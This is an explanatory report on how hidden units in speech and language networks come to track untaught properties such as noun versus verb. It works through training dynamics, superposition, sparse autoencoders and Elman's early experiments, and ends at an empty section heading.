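# How hidden units in neural networks come to track properties they were never taught, such as word class

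## Hidden units, word classes and what "not taught" means

A speech recogniser is a neural network that turns recorded speech into text. Its developers train it on recordings paired with transcripts. The network receives the sound and outputs letters or words, and a training program adjusts the network wherever its output differs from the transcript. The transcripts contain no grammatical labels, such as one marking *table* as a noun or *bring* as a verb. Yet when researchers play sentences to the trained network and record the activity between its input and its output, they often find that this activity differs between nouns and verbs.

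Networks that learn from sound alone also group words by class. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) found that spoken words of the same class produce similar internal activity in WavLM, a speech model trained without transcripts. The grouping was clearest for verbs, nouns and adpositions (words such as *in* and *by*). *Word class representations spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network* describes a similar grouping in a text network trained only to predict the next word.

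### Units, weights and training

A neural network consists of units, simple elements that each hold a single number, the activation. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the first affects the second. The units stand in layers. The first layer takes the input, the last gives the output, and everything in between is a hidden unit, which many papers call a neuron. A unit first adds up what reaches it:

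x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ + b

Here the y's are the activations of the units that feed into this one, the w's are the weights, and b is the bias, a constant that makes the unit easier or harder to switch on. The unit then passes x through a non-linear function, such as one that maps every number into the range from 0 to 1. Without the non-linear function, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer could.

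Training changes the weights and biases. The developers choose a training objective, a formula that scores the network's output on the training examples. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used the error

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

where y is the activation of an output unit, d is the activation it should have had, and the sum runs over all output units and all examples. Their procedure works backwards from the output layer and calculates the gradient ∂E/∂w for every weight, which is the rate at which the error would grow if that weight grew. Each weight then takes a small step the other way, Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε is a small positive number, and the cycle starts again. Current speech models have other objectives and more refined steps, but they learn on the same principle.

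Only the output units have a target d. Rumelhart and his co-authors described hidden units as those "whose actual or desired states are not specified by the task". Training corrects hidden units only according to their effect on the output, and nothing in the formula specifies what any of them should respond to.

Their best-known demonstration used two invented families of twelve people, one English and one Italian, with identical family trees. The network received a person and a relationship (Colin, aunt) and had to name the relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input held no information about who resembled whom. Six hidden units received the person's input. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, one of these units separated the English from the Italians, another tracked the person's generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. The network also got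 the four withheld facts right. This report calls a property "untaught" if, like nationality and generation here, it appears in neither the labels nor the objective.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

Speech arrives over time, and a plain layered network overwrites each input with the next. A recurrent network has a memory because its hidden layer receives its own previous activations along with the current input, so each state depends on all the earlier inputs. *Neural network models of language acquisition and processing*, by Frank, Monaghan and Tsoukala, traces the design to work by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman in 1990. DeepSpeech2, a speech recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu, has seven recurrent layers of 1,760 units each, which process the recording in both directions.

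A transformer has no such chain. Each of its layers uses self-attention, which compares every time step with every other one and mixes their contents, giving more weight to the steps that matter most for each one. The start of a sentence can therefore affect its end within a single layer. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced a speech model of the same name, whose smaller version has 12 transformer blocks. The model cuts the sound into steps of about 20 milliseconds, and each block puts out 768 numbers per step and has a wider inner layer of 3,072 units. A word that lasts 300 milliseconds covers about 15 steps, and when researchers describe the activity "for a word" in such a model, they usually mean an average over those steps.

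### What each speech model learns from

DeepSpeech2 is a supervised recogniser, trained from the first example to produce text. It takes in a spectrogram, a record of how strong each sound frequency is from moment to moment, and at every step it assigns a probability to each of 29 symbols: the 26 letters, a space, an apostrophe and a blank. The transcript does not mark when each letter occurs, so training raises the total probability of all the step-by-step sequences that yield the transcript once repeats and blanks are removed.

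wav2vec 2.0 starts without any text. During training the program hides about 49% of the time steps, in spans that average 299 milliseconds, and for each hidden step the model has to pick out the true piece of audio from 101 candidates. The 100 wrong ones come from other hidden steps of the same recording, so the speaker's voice and the noise of the room are of little help in choosing. Transcripts come in only with fine-tuning, a second and much shorter round of training. Baevski and colleagues needed very few of them: a large model that had trained on 53,200 hours of unlabelled speech reached a word error rate of 4.8% on clean recordings after ten minutes of transcribed speech, though a separate text-trained language model helped it to choose among possible transcripts.

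HuBERT also fills in hidden stretches, but with labels instead of audio. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, first used a standard grouping algorithm to sort short slices of sound into 100 clusters by their acoustics, then trained the model to predict the cluster number of each hidden slice. For a second round, they made 500 new clusters from the activations of the first model's sixth layer. The name is short for "Hidden-Unit BERT", but the hidden units in it are these clusters of sound, not the units of the network. HuBERT, too, gets text only in fine-tuning.

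Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, learned from 680,000 hours of internet audio with transcripts of uneven quality. Its encoder processes the sound, and its decoder writes the text piece by piece, using the encoder's activity and the words already written. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model" in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. A difference between nouns and verbs in the decoder could therefore come entirely from patterns in written text. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) compares wav2vec 2.0 with Whisper's encoder only. Text shaped the encoder too, because the corrections to its weights during training all started from errors in the text.

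### Word class

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define word classes by a word's grammatical relations to its neighbours and the endings it takes. They grant that word classes also have tendencies in meaning, like those in the schoolbook definitions of a noun as the name of a thing and a verb as the name of an action. But classifying by meaning alone would put some words in the wrong class. In *his pacing to and fro became quite annoying*, the word *pacing* describes an action but behaves as a noun, and the Korean word for "beautiful" describes a property but behaves as a verb.

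Position is a better guide to word class, and it allows a simple test. In *Linguistic Essentials*, adjectives are the words that fit the gap in "The ___ one is in the corner", such as *sad*, *green* and *fat*. The method also works on natural speech. Frank and his co-authors describe a 2003 study by Mintz of the 35 most frequent frames of this kind in speech to children, such as *put ___ in*. Within each frame, more than 90% of the words belonged to one class. Word class is thus largely a matter of where a word can appear, and a network trained on enough sequences has that information in its data. Why it would form a category from that information is a separate question.

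Many words belong to more than one class. *Record* is stressed on the first syllable as a noun and on the second as a verb, so its sound alone can show its class. *Run* sounds the same in *a long run* and *they run*, and only the context distinguishes the noun from the verb. *Back* can belong to six classes. In two standard collections of English text, Jurafsky and Martin count only 14 to 15% of the vocabulary as ambiguous, but those words are so common that they make up 55 to 67% of running text. Linguists also dispute the categories, and some argue that Tongan and Riau Indonesian do not separate nouns from verbs. A researcher who looks for nouns inside a network is the one who supplies that label.

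### Three degrees of "not taught"

A property can be almost necessary for a task even if the labels don't include it. Phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, may be an example in speech recognisers trained on text transcripts. English letters are a poor guide to sounds; the *g* in *bought*, for instance, is silent. In *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Belinkov and Glass (2017) therefore expected the network to represent phonemes internally, and trained a small classifier to identify the current speech sound from DeepSpeech2's activations. Using the best recurrent layer, the classifier was right on 33.7% of time steps, with 60 possible sounds; always guessing the most common sound would score 7.25%. The network may not strictly need phonemes, however, since it might get from sound to spelling through syllables or whole words. The classifier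 also did fairly well on the raw spectrogram, which is the network's input.

Word class can help an audio-only model predict hidden sounds, but the model may not need it. *Wave to Syntax* (Shen, Alishahi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example *The authors of the book are French*. If the program hides the sound of *are*, a model that registers the plural subject can reconstruct it better. Knowing that a noun is likelier than a verb after *the* would help in the same way. But the sounds on either side of the gap and familiarity with common word pairs also help, so a model could do fairly well without grammatical categories. Whether such models form them anyway has to be tested. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained six models of the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT types on 831 hours of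 spoken Dutch and compared them with a baseline network trained only on non-speech sounds. The Dutch-trained models separated the word classes better, so they had learned something from speech that training on other sounds does not provide.

In other cases the property is only correlated with something useful. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026) describes a model that learned to match spoken English with images and attended mainly to nouns, which tend to name what a picture shows. Visibility is what helps with the task, and a category of "visible things" would look much like a category of nouns until it was tested on words like *beauty* or *algorithm*. A pattern based on sound can similarly be mistaken for a grammatical one. *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models* (2025) found that a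 single geometric pattern in wav2vec links English nouns to their plurals and verbs to their *-s* forms, two endings that share a final sound but have different grammatical functions.

A property's place on this scale can change with the task. *Road* and *rode* sound alike, so word class is more useful to a recogniser that must spell them than to a model that only fills in audio. Consistent with this, Shen and colleagues could read sentence structure better from models after fine-tuning on transcripts, and *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that the same step increased the share of word-level and syntactic information in large wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models.

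### Readable, carried by one unit, used

The statement that a network "represents nouns" can mean three things. The weakest is that word class is readable, meaning that someone can work out from the network's activations whether the current word is a noun. This is usually done by training a probe, a small model that takes the frozen network's activations as input. A probe may score well just because the network encodes which word it has heard. Jurafsky and Martin note that giving every English word its most frequent class, regardless of context, is right about 92% of the time. Audio-only models do encode word identity. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) reports that a probe could identify words with somewhat more than 90% accuracy from the best layers of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, and that the overall pattern remained after the researchers removed what phoneme labels could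 predict.

A stronger claim is that a single unit carries the category, as one unit in the family-tree network carried nationality. Selectivity measures how much more strongly a unit responds to one category than to others. A category can be readable even when no single unit carries it. Suppose two units have activations of (0.9, 0.7) for one noun and (0.3, 0.1) for another, and (0.7, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.3) for two verbs. No cut-off on either unit sorts the words correctly, but the first activation minus the second is +0.2 for both nouns and −0.2 for both verbs. This is a distributed code, in which a pattern across several units represents the category.

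Storing properties this way is useful when a network has more of them than it has units. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* describes a layer of three units as a space with three axes. Three properties can each have their own axis, but a fourth has to lie at an angle to the axes and will interfere with the others. The interference does little harm if the properties are rarely active at the same time. Researchers call this superposition. Because of it, a search through single units can miss a category that the network represents well, and one unit may respond to several unrelated things.

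The third claim is that the network uses the category, meaning that its output would change if the category were removed. A successful probe or a selective unit doesn't establish this, because a network can hold information that later layers don't use. Rumelhart and colleagues had some evidence of use in their family-tree network, because they shrank every weight by 0.2% after each change. Only weights that kept reducing the error could stay large, and these included the connections that made one unit a nationality unit. Nobody has inferred the role of a noun direction in a large speech model this directly from the weights. To test that role, a researcher has to intervene, for example by ablation, which sets a unit to zero or to its average activation, and then check whether the transcript gets worse.

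## Why a network would form a category it was never given

Words of one class occur in the same positions, so *dog* and *cat* come before many of the same words, such as *is* and *ran*. A network that predicts the next word therefore needs similar outputs after both. The simplest way to produce them is to have similar hidden activity for the two words, so that one set of outgoing weights serves both. This sharing matters most when the network has fewer hidden units than words, because it then has no room for a separate set of predictions for each word. Linguists call the link between a word's class and the positions it occurs in the distributional hypothesis, and trace it to Zellig Harris's work of 1954. Elman tested it with small networks in 1990.

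### A language of four words

Suppose a language has four equally frequent words, and each word fixes the probabilities of the next one:

| Current word | next: dog | next: cat | next: run | next: sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| run | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| sleep | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

A network with one input unit and one output unit per word is trained to reproduce this table by minimising squared error. All its units are linear. The average of the four rows is 0.25 in every column, and the biases of the output units can supply that average, so the hidden layer has to supply only each row's deviation from it. For *dog* this is (−0.25, −0.25, 0.35, 0.15), and for *run* it is (0.35, 0.15, −0.25, −0.25).

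A singular value decomposition breaks this table into patterns. Each pattern has one score for every current word and one for every next word, and its singular value measures its strength. The singular values are 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. In the strongest pattern, *dog* and *cat* score +0.5, and *run* and *sleep* score −0.5. The two patterns with singular value 0.2 separate *dog* from *cat* and *run* from *sleep*.

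A single linear hidden unit can represent only one pattern. If it represents the strongest one, the network predicts *run* and *sleep* with probability 0.5 each after either noun, and *dog* and *cat* with probability 0.5 each after either verb. The total squared error falls from 1.08 to 0.08, so the unit captures about 93% of the variation. A unit that responded only to *dog* would reduce the error by at most 0.36, even if the biases readjusted. A single unit therefore reduces error most by separating nouns from verbs, although the training data don't label words as either.

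However, the unit's positive activity could mean either that the current word is a noun or that the next word will be a verb, because in this language the two always occur together. In English, the classes of the current and next words are not so closely linked. For example, *the* and *green* belong to different classes, but both lead to nouns. A unit in a next-word predictor may therefore track the class of the next word instead of the current one.

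### Strong patterns come first

A network with enough hidden units for all three patterns still learns the noun–verb pattern first. The reason lies in the way two layers of weights train together, which Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out for linear networks with a hidden layer. Let W₁ hold the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it, so that the output is ŷ = W₂W₁x. One training step changes them by

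ΔW₁ = λ W₂ᵀ(y − ŷ)xᵀ  and  ΔW₂ = λ (y − ŷ)hᵀ

where h holds the hidden activations, y is the correct output and λ is a small learning rate. The change in W₁ is proportional to W₂, and the change in W₂ is proportional to h, which depends on W₁. If both start near zero, both change slowly at first. Once a pattern has begun to grow in one layer, it grows faster in the other, and the stronger it is in the data, the sooner this takes off. A pattern with singular value s, starting from a small strength ε, comes within ε of its full strength after

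t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where τ is a constant set by the learning rate and the number of examples.

With ε = 0.001, the noun–verb pattern takes 6.9τ to learn and the difference between *dog* and *cat* takes 26.5τ. The network learns the class about four times faster than the differences between words, and this ratio approaches five as the starting weights shrink. At 10τ the network fully separates nouns from verbs, but the *dog*–*cat* pattern has reached only about a fifth of its final strength. A network without a hidden layer has a learning time of τ ln(s/ε), which gives 6.9τ and 5.3τ, so it learns the two patterns at almost the same time.

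Saxe and his co-authors also calculated when a category is too faint to learn at all. Take a collection of Nₒ items and N_f features, in which a category of Kₒ items shares K_f features. Each of those features occurs with probability p inside the category and with a lower probability q elsewhere. The category's coherence is

C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

and a category with C of 1 or less leaves no trace in the network. The threshold is low. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a category of 40 items and 40 features passes it with C = 1.26 if the bracketed term equals 1. Nouns and verbs each make up a large part of a vocabulary, so by this measure even a slight preference for certain neighbours could be enough.

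### From four words to real text

Language models train with cross-entropy instead of squared error. Cross-entropy penalises a model for giving a low probability to the word that came next. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) builds on an earlier proof about what happens when such training runs for a very long time. In the limit, the part of the output scores that keeps growing depends only on which words ever follow each context, not on how often they do. In the four-word language, the same two words can follow both *dog* and *cat*, so this part of the scores loses every difference between them and keeps only the noun–verb pattern.

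They also tested the idea on text from TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories. They took 1,000 words and 10,000 frequent contexts of two to six words, and recorded which words followed which contexts. They then decomposed this table into patterns and grouped the words by the signs of their scores on the strongest ones. Combinations of five to seven patterns yielded groups of past-tense verbs, present-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names. Contexts fell into matching groups. Those ending in *want to* or *have to* had the same signs as infinitives, and those ending in *was so* or *was very* had the same signs as descriptive adjectives. Single patterns were mostly hard to interpret. Real text evidently has the kind of grammatical structure the argument requires, but that structure is spread across several patterns rather than lying on a single noun–verb axis.

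Other word statistics favour other categories. word2vec, an older method, gives every word a vector and trains these vectors to predict which words occur near each other, regardless of order. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved the training of a close approximation to it. What the model learns comes from the table

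M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if the words were independent. The model learns the patterns in this table one at a time, strongest first, as in Saxe's networks. But after training on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, its three strongest directions stood for biography, government and geography. These are topics, not word classes.

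The four-word language suggests why. The solved model has a single vector per word, and training pulls together the vectors of words that occur side by side. *Dog* often stands next to *run* and never next to *cat*. If the model counts only immediate neighbours, it groups *dog* with *run* and *cat* with *sleep*, the pairs with probability 0.6, and cannot store the noun–verb pattern. A next-word predictor has separate weights for the input word and the predicted word, so it can place *dog* and *cat* together because the same words follow them. *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) found that language models learned part of speech earlier than topic, which fits this explanation.

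A pattern of this kind does not depend on any particular pair of words occurring together. Vectors for the months of the year form a circle in many language models, because months that are close in time occur together more often. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics of English Wikipedia and still recovered the circle, in the right order. Other words that vary with the season, such as *ski* and *beach*, were enough to place the months. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar finding for yes-or-no attributes such as gender. The relation between *king* and *queen* survives in the vectors even without the sentences that contain both words. Word class affects the neighbours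 of almost every word, so its pattern should be at least as robust.

### Why the theory predicts a direction and not a unit

With one hidden unit, the noun–verb pattern has only one place to go. With two, Saxe's solution puts the noun–verb pattern in one and the *dog*–*cat* pattern in the other, but only as one possibility among infinitely many. The activations would be (0.50, 0.32) for *dog*, (0.50, −0.32) for *cat*, and (−0.50, 0) for both verbs. Now rotate these points by 45 degrees, so that the first unit holds the sum of the two numbers divided by √2 and the second holds their difference divided by √2:

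| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| cat | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| run | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| sleep | −0.35 | −0.35 |

The first unit now looks like a detector for *dog* and the second like a detector for *cat*. If the outgoing weights undergo the same rotation, the network's output does not change. Neither does the sum of the squared weights, so shrinking the weights during training would not favour either version. The class is still there as a direction, since the two activations add up to 0.71 for both nouns and −0.71 for both verbs. In general, if R is any rotation, W₂Rᵀ and RW₁ give the same product as W₂ and W₁, so training should not favour the version in which one unit carries the class.

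In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, two networks that started from different small random weights ended with very different responses in their individual units, but nearly identical similarities between items. In a linear layer with 1,760 units, as wide as those of DeepSpeech2, a randomly rotated noun–verb direction would typically have a component of only about 2.4% of its length on any one unit. Sometimes the data do not even fix the direction. Nava and Wyart (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that patterns of equal strength can mix freely, as the two patterns of strength 0.2 can in the four-word language.

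### How non-linear functions favour single units

Real networks apply a non-linear function to each hidden unit separately, which breaks the symmetry. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose a layer has to record whether a word is a noun and whether it is stressed. If each property has its own unit, the activations are (1, 0) for an unstressed noun, (0, 1) for a stressed word that is not a noun, and (1, 1) for a stressed noun. ReLU leaves all of these activations unchanged.

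After a rotation by 45 degrees, the unstressed noun would be at (0.71, −0.71) and the stressed noun at (1.41, 0). ReLU changes the first point to (0.71, 0), which puts both nouns on a line with (0, 0), the point for a word with neither property. No weighted sum gives 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at both nouns, so information about whether a word is a noun becomes much harder for the next layer to use. A large bias could prevent this by keeping every activation above zero, but the units would then behave like linear ones. ReLU therefore favours representing each property in a single unit, but does not require it.

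Researchers say that a layer with such preferred axes has a privileged basis. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* notes that the tendency to represent a property with a single unit is strong if the layer has fewer properties to represent than units. In a transformer such as wav2vec 2.0, the non-linear function acts on the 3,072 units of each block's inner layer, so a noun unit is more likely there than among the 768 numbers that the block passes on.

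### Superposition

The opposite pull comes from a shortage of units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in a very small network, which *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) writes as

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The input x lists how active each of several properties is. The matrix W compresses this list into a smaller number of hidden dimensions, Wᵀ expands it again, and the network is trained to make the output x̂ equal the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives an example with five properties and two hidden dimensions. If the properties are often active together, the network stores only the two most important, each on its own axis. If they are rarely active, it can store all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

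The pentagon shows how this works and when it fails. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31 (the cosine of the angle), while arrows further apart overlap by −0.81. If only the first property is active, the expansion gives 1 for that property, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A bias of −0.31 followed by ReLU removes all the false signals, and slightly longer arrows bring the true one back to 1. But if the first and third properties are active at once, each cancels most of the other, and the second receives 0.62. The network then outputs a positive value for the second property, which is absent, and zero for the two that are present.

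Each of the two hidden dimensions also helps store at least four of the five properties, so it responds to several unrelated things. Vision researchers had found such units well before superposition was offered as an explanation. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 study in which individual units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. Superposition is not the only possible cause, because in the rotated four-word network both units mix a class with a word difference even though the layer has room to store the two properties separately.

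Superposition works best for properties that are rarely active, but nouns are common in any text. A noun property would therefore be active much of the time and would interfere with any property that shared its direction. Going by the small network, it should get a direction largely to itself, while rarer properties, such as being the name of a river, share directions. The noun direction could still be spread across several units.

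### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores its properties as overlapping directions, researchers can try to recover them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the first one's activations. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, give the equations and apply the method to Whisper's encoder. It turns a list of activations h into a much longer list of features z, and then rebuilds h from it:

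z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets most features to zero, such as ReLU or a rule that keeps only the largest values. Each column of W_dec is the direction in the original activations that belongs to one feature. Training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z)

so the features have to reproduce the activations (the first term) while few of them are active (the second). Ω is usually the sum of the features' absolute values, and λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. If the network really did build h by adding up a few directions from a large set, then using those same directions is an economical way to rebuild it. For the small version of Whisper, the autoencoder has 6,144 features for 768 activations, and for the large version 10,240 for 1,280. Both keep 50 features active at a time.

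A sparse autoencoder's loss rewards rebuilding a network's activity from few active features, whether or not those features match grammatical categories. The autoencoder could rebuild the activity for nouns from a single noun feature, or from narrower features for names, plurals and abstract nouns. Paulo and Belrose also state in the title of their 2026 paper, cited in *Learning to Read Out* (2026), that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Finding a noun feature in one autoencoder is therefore a reason to look for the same direction by other methods.

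### Non-linear learning, ambiguous words and sound

The exact results on learning order hold for linear networks with squared error. Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw the same order in a small transformer trained with cross-entropy, but they could prove it only for squared error. The transformer separated animals from plants by the 20th pass through its data and made finer distinctions later. They also assumed that the hidden layer has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, but in most language models it has fewer.

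Non-linear functions change what a network learns as well as where it stores it. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, asked how far the direction for a property stays the same when something else changes. For word class, one could compare the noun–verb direction in one speaker's voice with that in another's. In their linear network, the cosine between two such directions ends at

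α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

where νₓ and ν_y measure, for the inputs and for the training targets, how strong the part of the difference that changes between speakers is relative to the part that both share. If the targets list the property as a separate label, ν_y is zero and the two directions line up perfectly. An untaught property has no such guarantee: with νₓ = 1 and ν_y = 0.25, α is only 0.33. In ReLU networks the targets matter less and the inputs matter more, so for a speech network the similarity of sounds should have a larger say in which directions form.

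Ambiguous words are a problem for any theory that gives each word one vector. In the four-word language, a word used equally often as a noun and as a verb would be followed by each of the four words about equally often, and would score near zero on the noun–verb pattern. Nava and Wyart left ambiguous words out of their test. Karkada and colleagues ran into this problem with *May*, which is both a month and a verb. When they gave a large language model a prompt that made the meaning clear, the circle of months became rounder from layer to layer. Their theory doesn't explain how the model does this, because it covers only word-pair statistics.

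The largest gap concerns sound. In the worked example, each word switches on its own input unit, and no word resembles another. Saxe and his co-authors likewise assumed inputs with almost no correlations. Speech doesn't fit this assumption, because different words can sound the same, as *road* and *rode* do, and the same word sounds different from each speaker. Karkada and colleagues expect exact solutions to be harder to obtain for inputs of this kind. A recogniser's task also differs from that of a next-word predictor, which must predict a word it has not received and can use word class to narrow the choice. A speech recogniser receives the sound of the word, so class can lower its error only where that sound fits more than one spelling. The noun–verb pattern should therefore be weaker in a recogniser than in a text model, and by the same theory the recogniser should learn it later.

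## Small networks trained on controlled data

The early experiments on categories that networks were never taught used networks small enough to inspect unit by unit, and data whose structure the researchers knew. These networks included Geoffrey Hinton's family-tree network of 1986 and NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to turn English spelling into pronunciation. NETtalk's hidden activity separated vowels from consonants. Within a few years, Jeffrey Elman experimented with recorded sound and with the order of words in sentences, which neither of these networks had used.

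### Nine recorded syllables

Elman and Zipser (1988), in *Learning the hidden structure of speech*, made 505 recordings of one man saying *ba*, *bi*, *bu*, *da*, *di*, *du*, *ga*, *gi* and *gu*. They chose these syllables because a consonant's acoustic pattern depends heavily on the vowel after it. The patterns for the *d* in *da* and *du* differ greatly, for example, though listeners hear the same consonant. Each recording became a grid of 16 frequency ranges by 20 time steps of 3.2 milliseconds, which gave the network 320 input units. Two to six hidden units connected the input units to the output units.

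In the simplest task, the network had to name the syllable, the vowel or the consonant. It learned from half of the recordings and misidentified 16% of syllables, 1.5% of vowels and 7.9% of consonants in the other half. Randomly distorting the training sounds reduced these error rates to 10%, 0.3% and 5%.

Another version of the task tested whether the network would form categories it had not been taught. Elman and Zipser cut a consonant portion and a vowel portion out of each syllable, which gave 18 types of sound, and labeled each type with a random nine-digit binary code. Nothing in the codes indicated which types belonged together. After a million training steps, one of the six hidden units was on for all nine consonant portions and off for all nine vowel portions. Another was on only for *d*, whichever vowel followed. A third was on for both *g* and the vowel *i*, which could be told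 apart by whether the consonant unit was also on.

The consonant–vowel unit is less surprising, since the start of a *b* and the middle of an *a* sound very different. The *d* unit is more interesting because it grouped sounds that vary a lot, but there was only one speaker, so the unit may have relied on something peculiar to his voice.

Elman and Zipser then trained a network without labels to reproduce its input through a hidden layer of two to ten units. In one network with six hidden units, one unit was strongly on for every syllable with *a* and off for the other vowels. Two more were on for two of the consonants and off for the third. Two matched no standard category, and units like these were common. Retraining from a new random start produced different units of the same general kinds. The fewer hidden units a network had, the more closely they followed the familiar sounds.

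The results were harder to interpret when Elman and Zipser trained a network with eight hidden units on 15 minutes of running speech. Each unit tended to hold a steady level for about the length of a syllable, but they could not say what any of the units stood for. They then trained a second network, which would now count as a probe, to name the nine syllables from the activity of these eight units. Its error rate was 13.5%, or 5.8% if *ga* was left out. The syllables could therefore be identified from the eight units together, even though no single unit had a clear meaning.

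### A language of 29 words

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, turned to word order. He wrote a program that produced sentences such as *woman smash plate* and *cat move* from 29 nouns and verbs. It filled templates whose slots called for particular kinds of word, for example:

| Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|
| human | verb of eating | food |
| human | verb of perception | inanimate object |
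| aggressive animal | verb of destruction | breakable object |
| animal | verb such as *move* | (none) |

His table lists 16 templates, although his text gives the number as 15. All start with a noun and a verb, and 12 add a second noun. The program generated 10,000 sentences, about 27,500 words in all, and ran them together with no mark between them.

The network had 31 input units, one for each word and two spare, so the input for *cat* was no more like the input for *mouse* than like the input for *smash*. It also had 150 hidden units and 150 context units, which served as its memory by holding the hidden units' previous activations. Its only task was to predict the next word, and it went through the text six times.

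The network could not predict every word correctly, because several verbs can follow *woman*. Elman therefore compared its outputs with how often each word came next after the same beginning of a sentence. The cosine between the two averaged 0.916, where 1 would mean identical proportions. He then froze the weights, ran the text through once more and recorded the 150 hidden activations at every word. For each of the 29 distinct words, he averaged the recordings into one list of 150 numbers.

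He compared these lists using hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree from the distances between them. Each word starts as its own group, and the procedure joins the two closest groups. It then calculates the new group's distance from each of the others, for instance by averaging over the members, and repeats these steps until only one group remains. The height of each fork is the distance between the two groups joined there.

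For example, in the four-word language from the discussion of theory, the two hidden units had activations of (0.50, 0.32) for *dog*, (0.50, −0.32) for *cat*, and (−0.50, 0) for both verbs. *Run* and *sleep* join first, at a distance of 0, and *dog* and *cat* join next, at 0.64. Every noun is 1.05 from every verb, so the two pairs join last, and the top fork of the tree separates nouns from verbs.

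The top fork of Elman's tree also separated nouns from verbs. Below it, the verbs split into those that need an object, those that take none and those that can do either. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. Breakable things and food formed separate groups among the inanimate nouns. All these distinctions affect which words can appear together in the templates, but the network received no labels for them.

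A tree like this does not show whether any single unit represents a word class. Rotating the activations doesn't change the distances between them, so the tree would look the same whether one unit encoded the whole difference between nouns and verbs or all 150 shared it. Elman thought that the activation of one unit might well mean nothing on its own. The procedure will also produce a tree from random numbers, so the tree is evidence of word classes only to the extent that its branches match categories known from other sources.

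### A new word, and a problem with averages

Elman also tested a word that was not in the training data. He replaced *man* with *zog*, which had its own input pattern, and ran 10,000 new sentences through the network without further training. In the new tree, *zog* appeared where *man* had been. The network had learned nothing about *zog* itself, so the word's position must have come from the words before it, whose traces were in the context units.

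But the same fact creates a problem, which Elman credits Tony Plate with pointing out. Hidden activity depends strongly on the preceding words, and in this language words of one class follow the same kinds of words. The average hidden activity over all the contexts of *cat* will therefore be similar to the average for *mouse*, even in a network that has learned nothing. This could also explain the position of *zog*, which occurred in exactly the same contexts as *man*.

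Elman also clustered all of the roughly 27,500 recordings without averaging them. The upper part of the tree stayed the same, and no occurrence of a word fell into another word's branch, so averaging had not created the groups. Without a comparison to an untrained network, whose context units also pass on traces of the preceding words, it is hard to say how much of the tree came from training.

The unaveraged recordings also showed differences that the averages had hidden. Recordings for *boy* at the start of a sentence mostly formed a separate group from those for *boy* at the end, and the same was true of *girl*.

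Averages can be misleading for ambiguous words. None of Elman's words was both a noun and a verb, as *run* is in English. If a network represents the two uses very differently, its average for *run* will fall somewhere between them, perhaps at a point the network never reaches while reading. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) averages each word separately within each class, so that *walk* has one average as a noun and another as a verb. It then divides these averages into a part that belongs to the word in either class, a part that belongs to the class whatever the word, and a remainder specific to that word in that class. The part that belongs to the class is the closest averages can get to a noun representation. Averaging still removes differences between contexts within one class.

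### Sentences inside sentences

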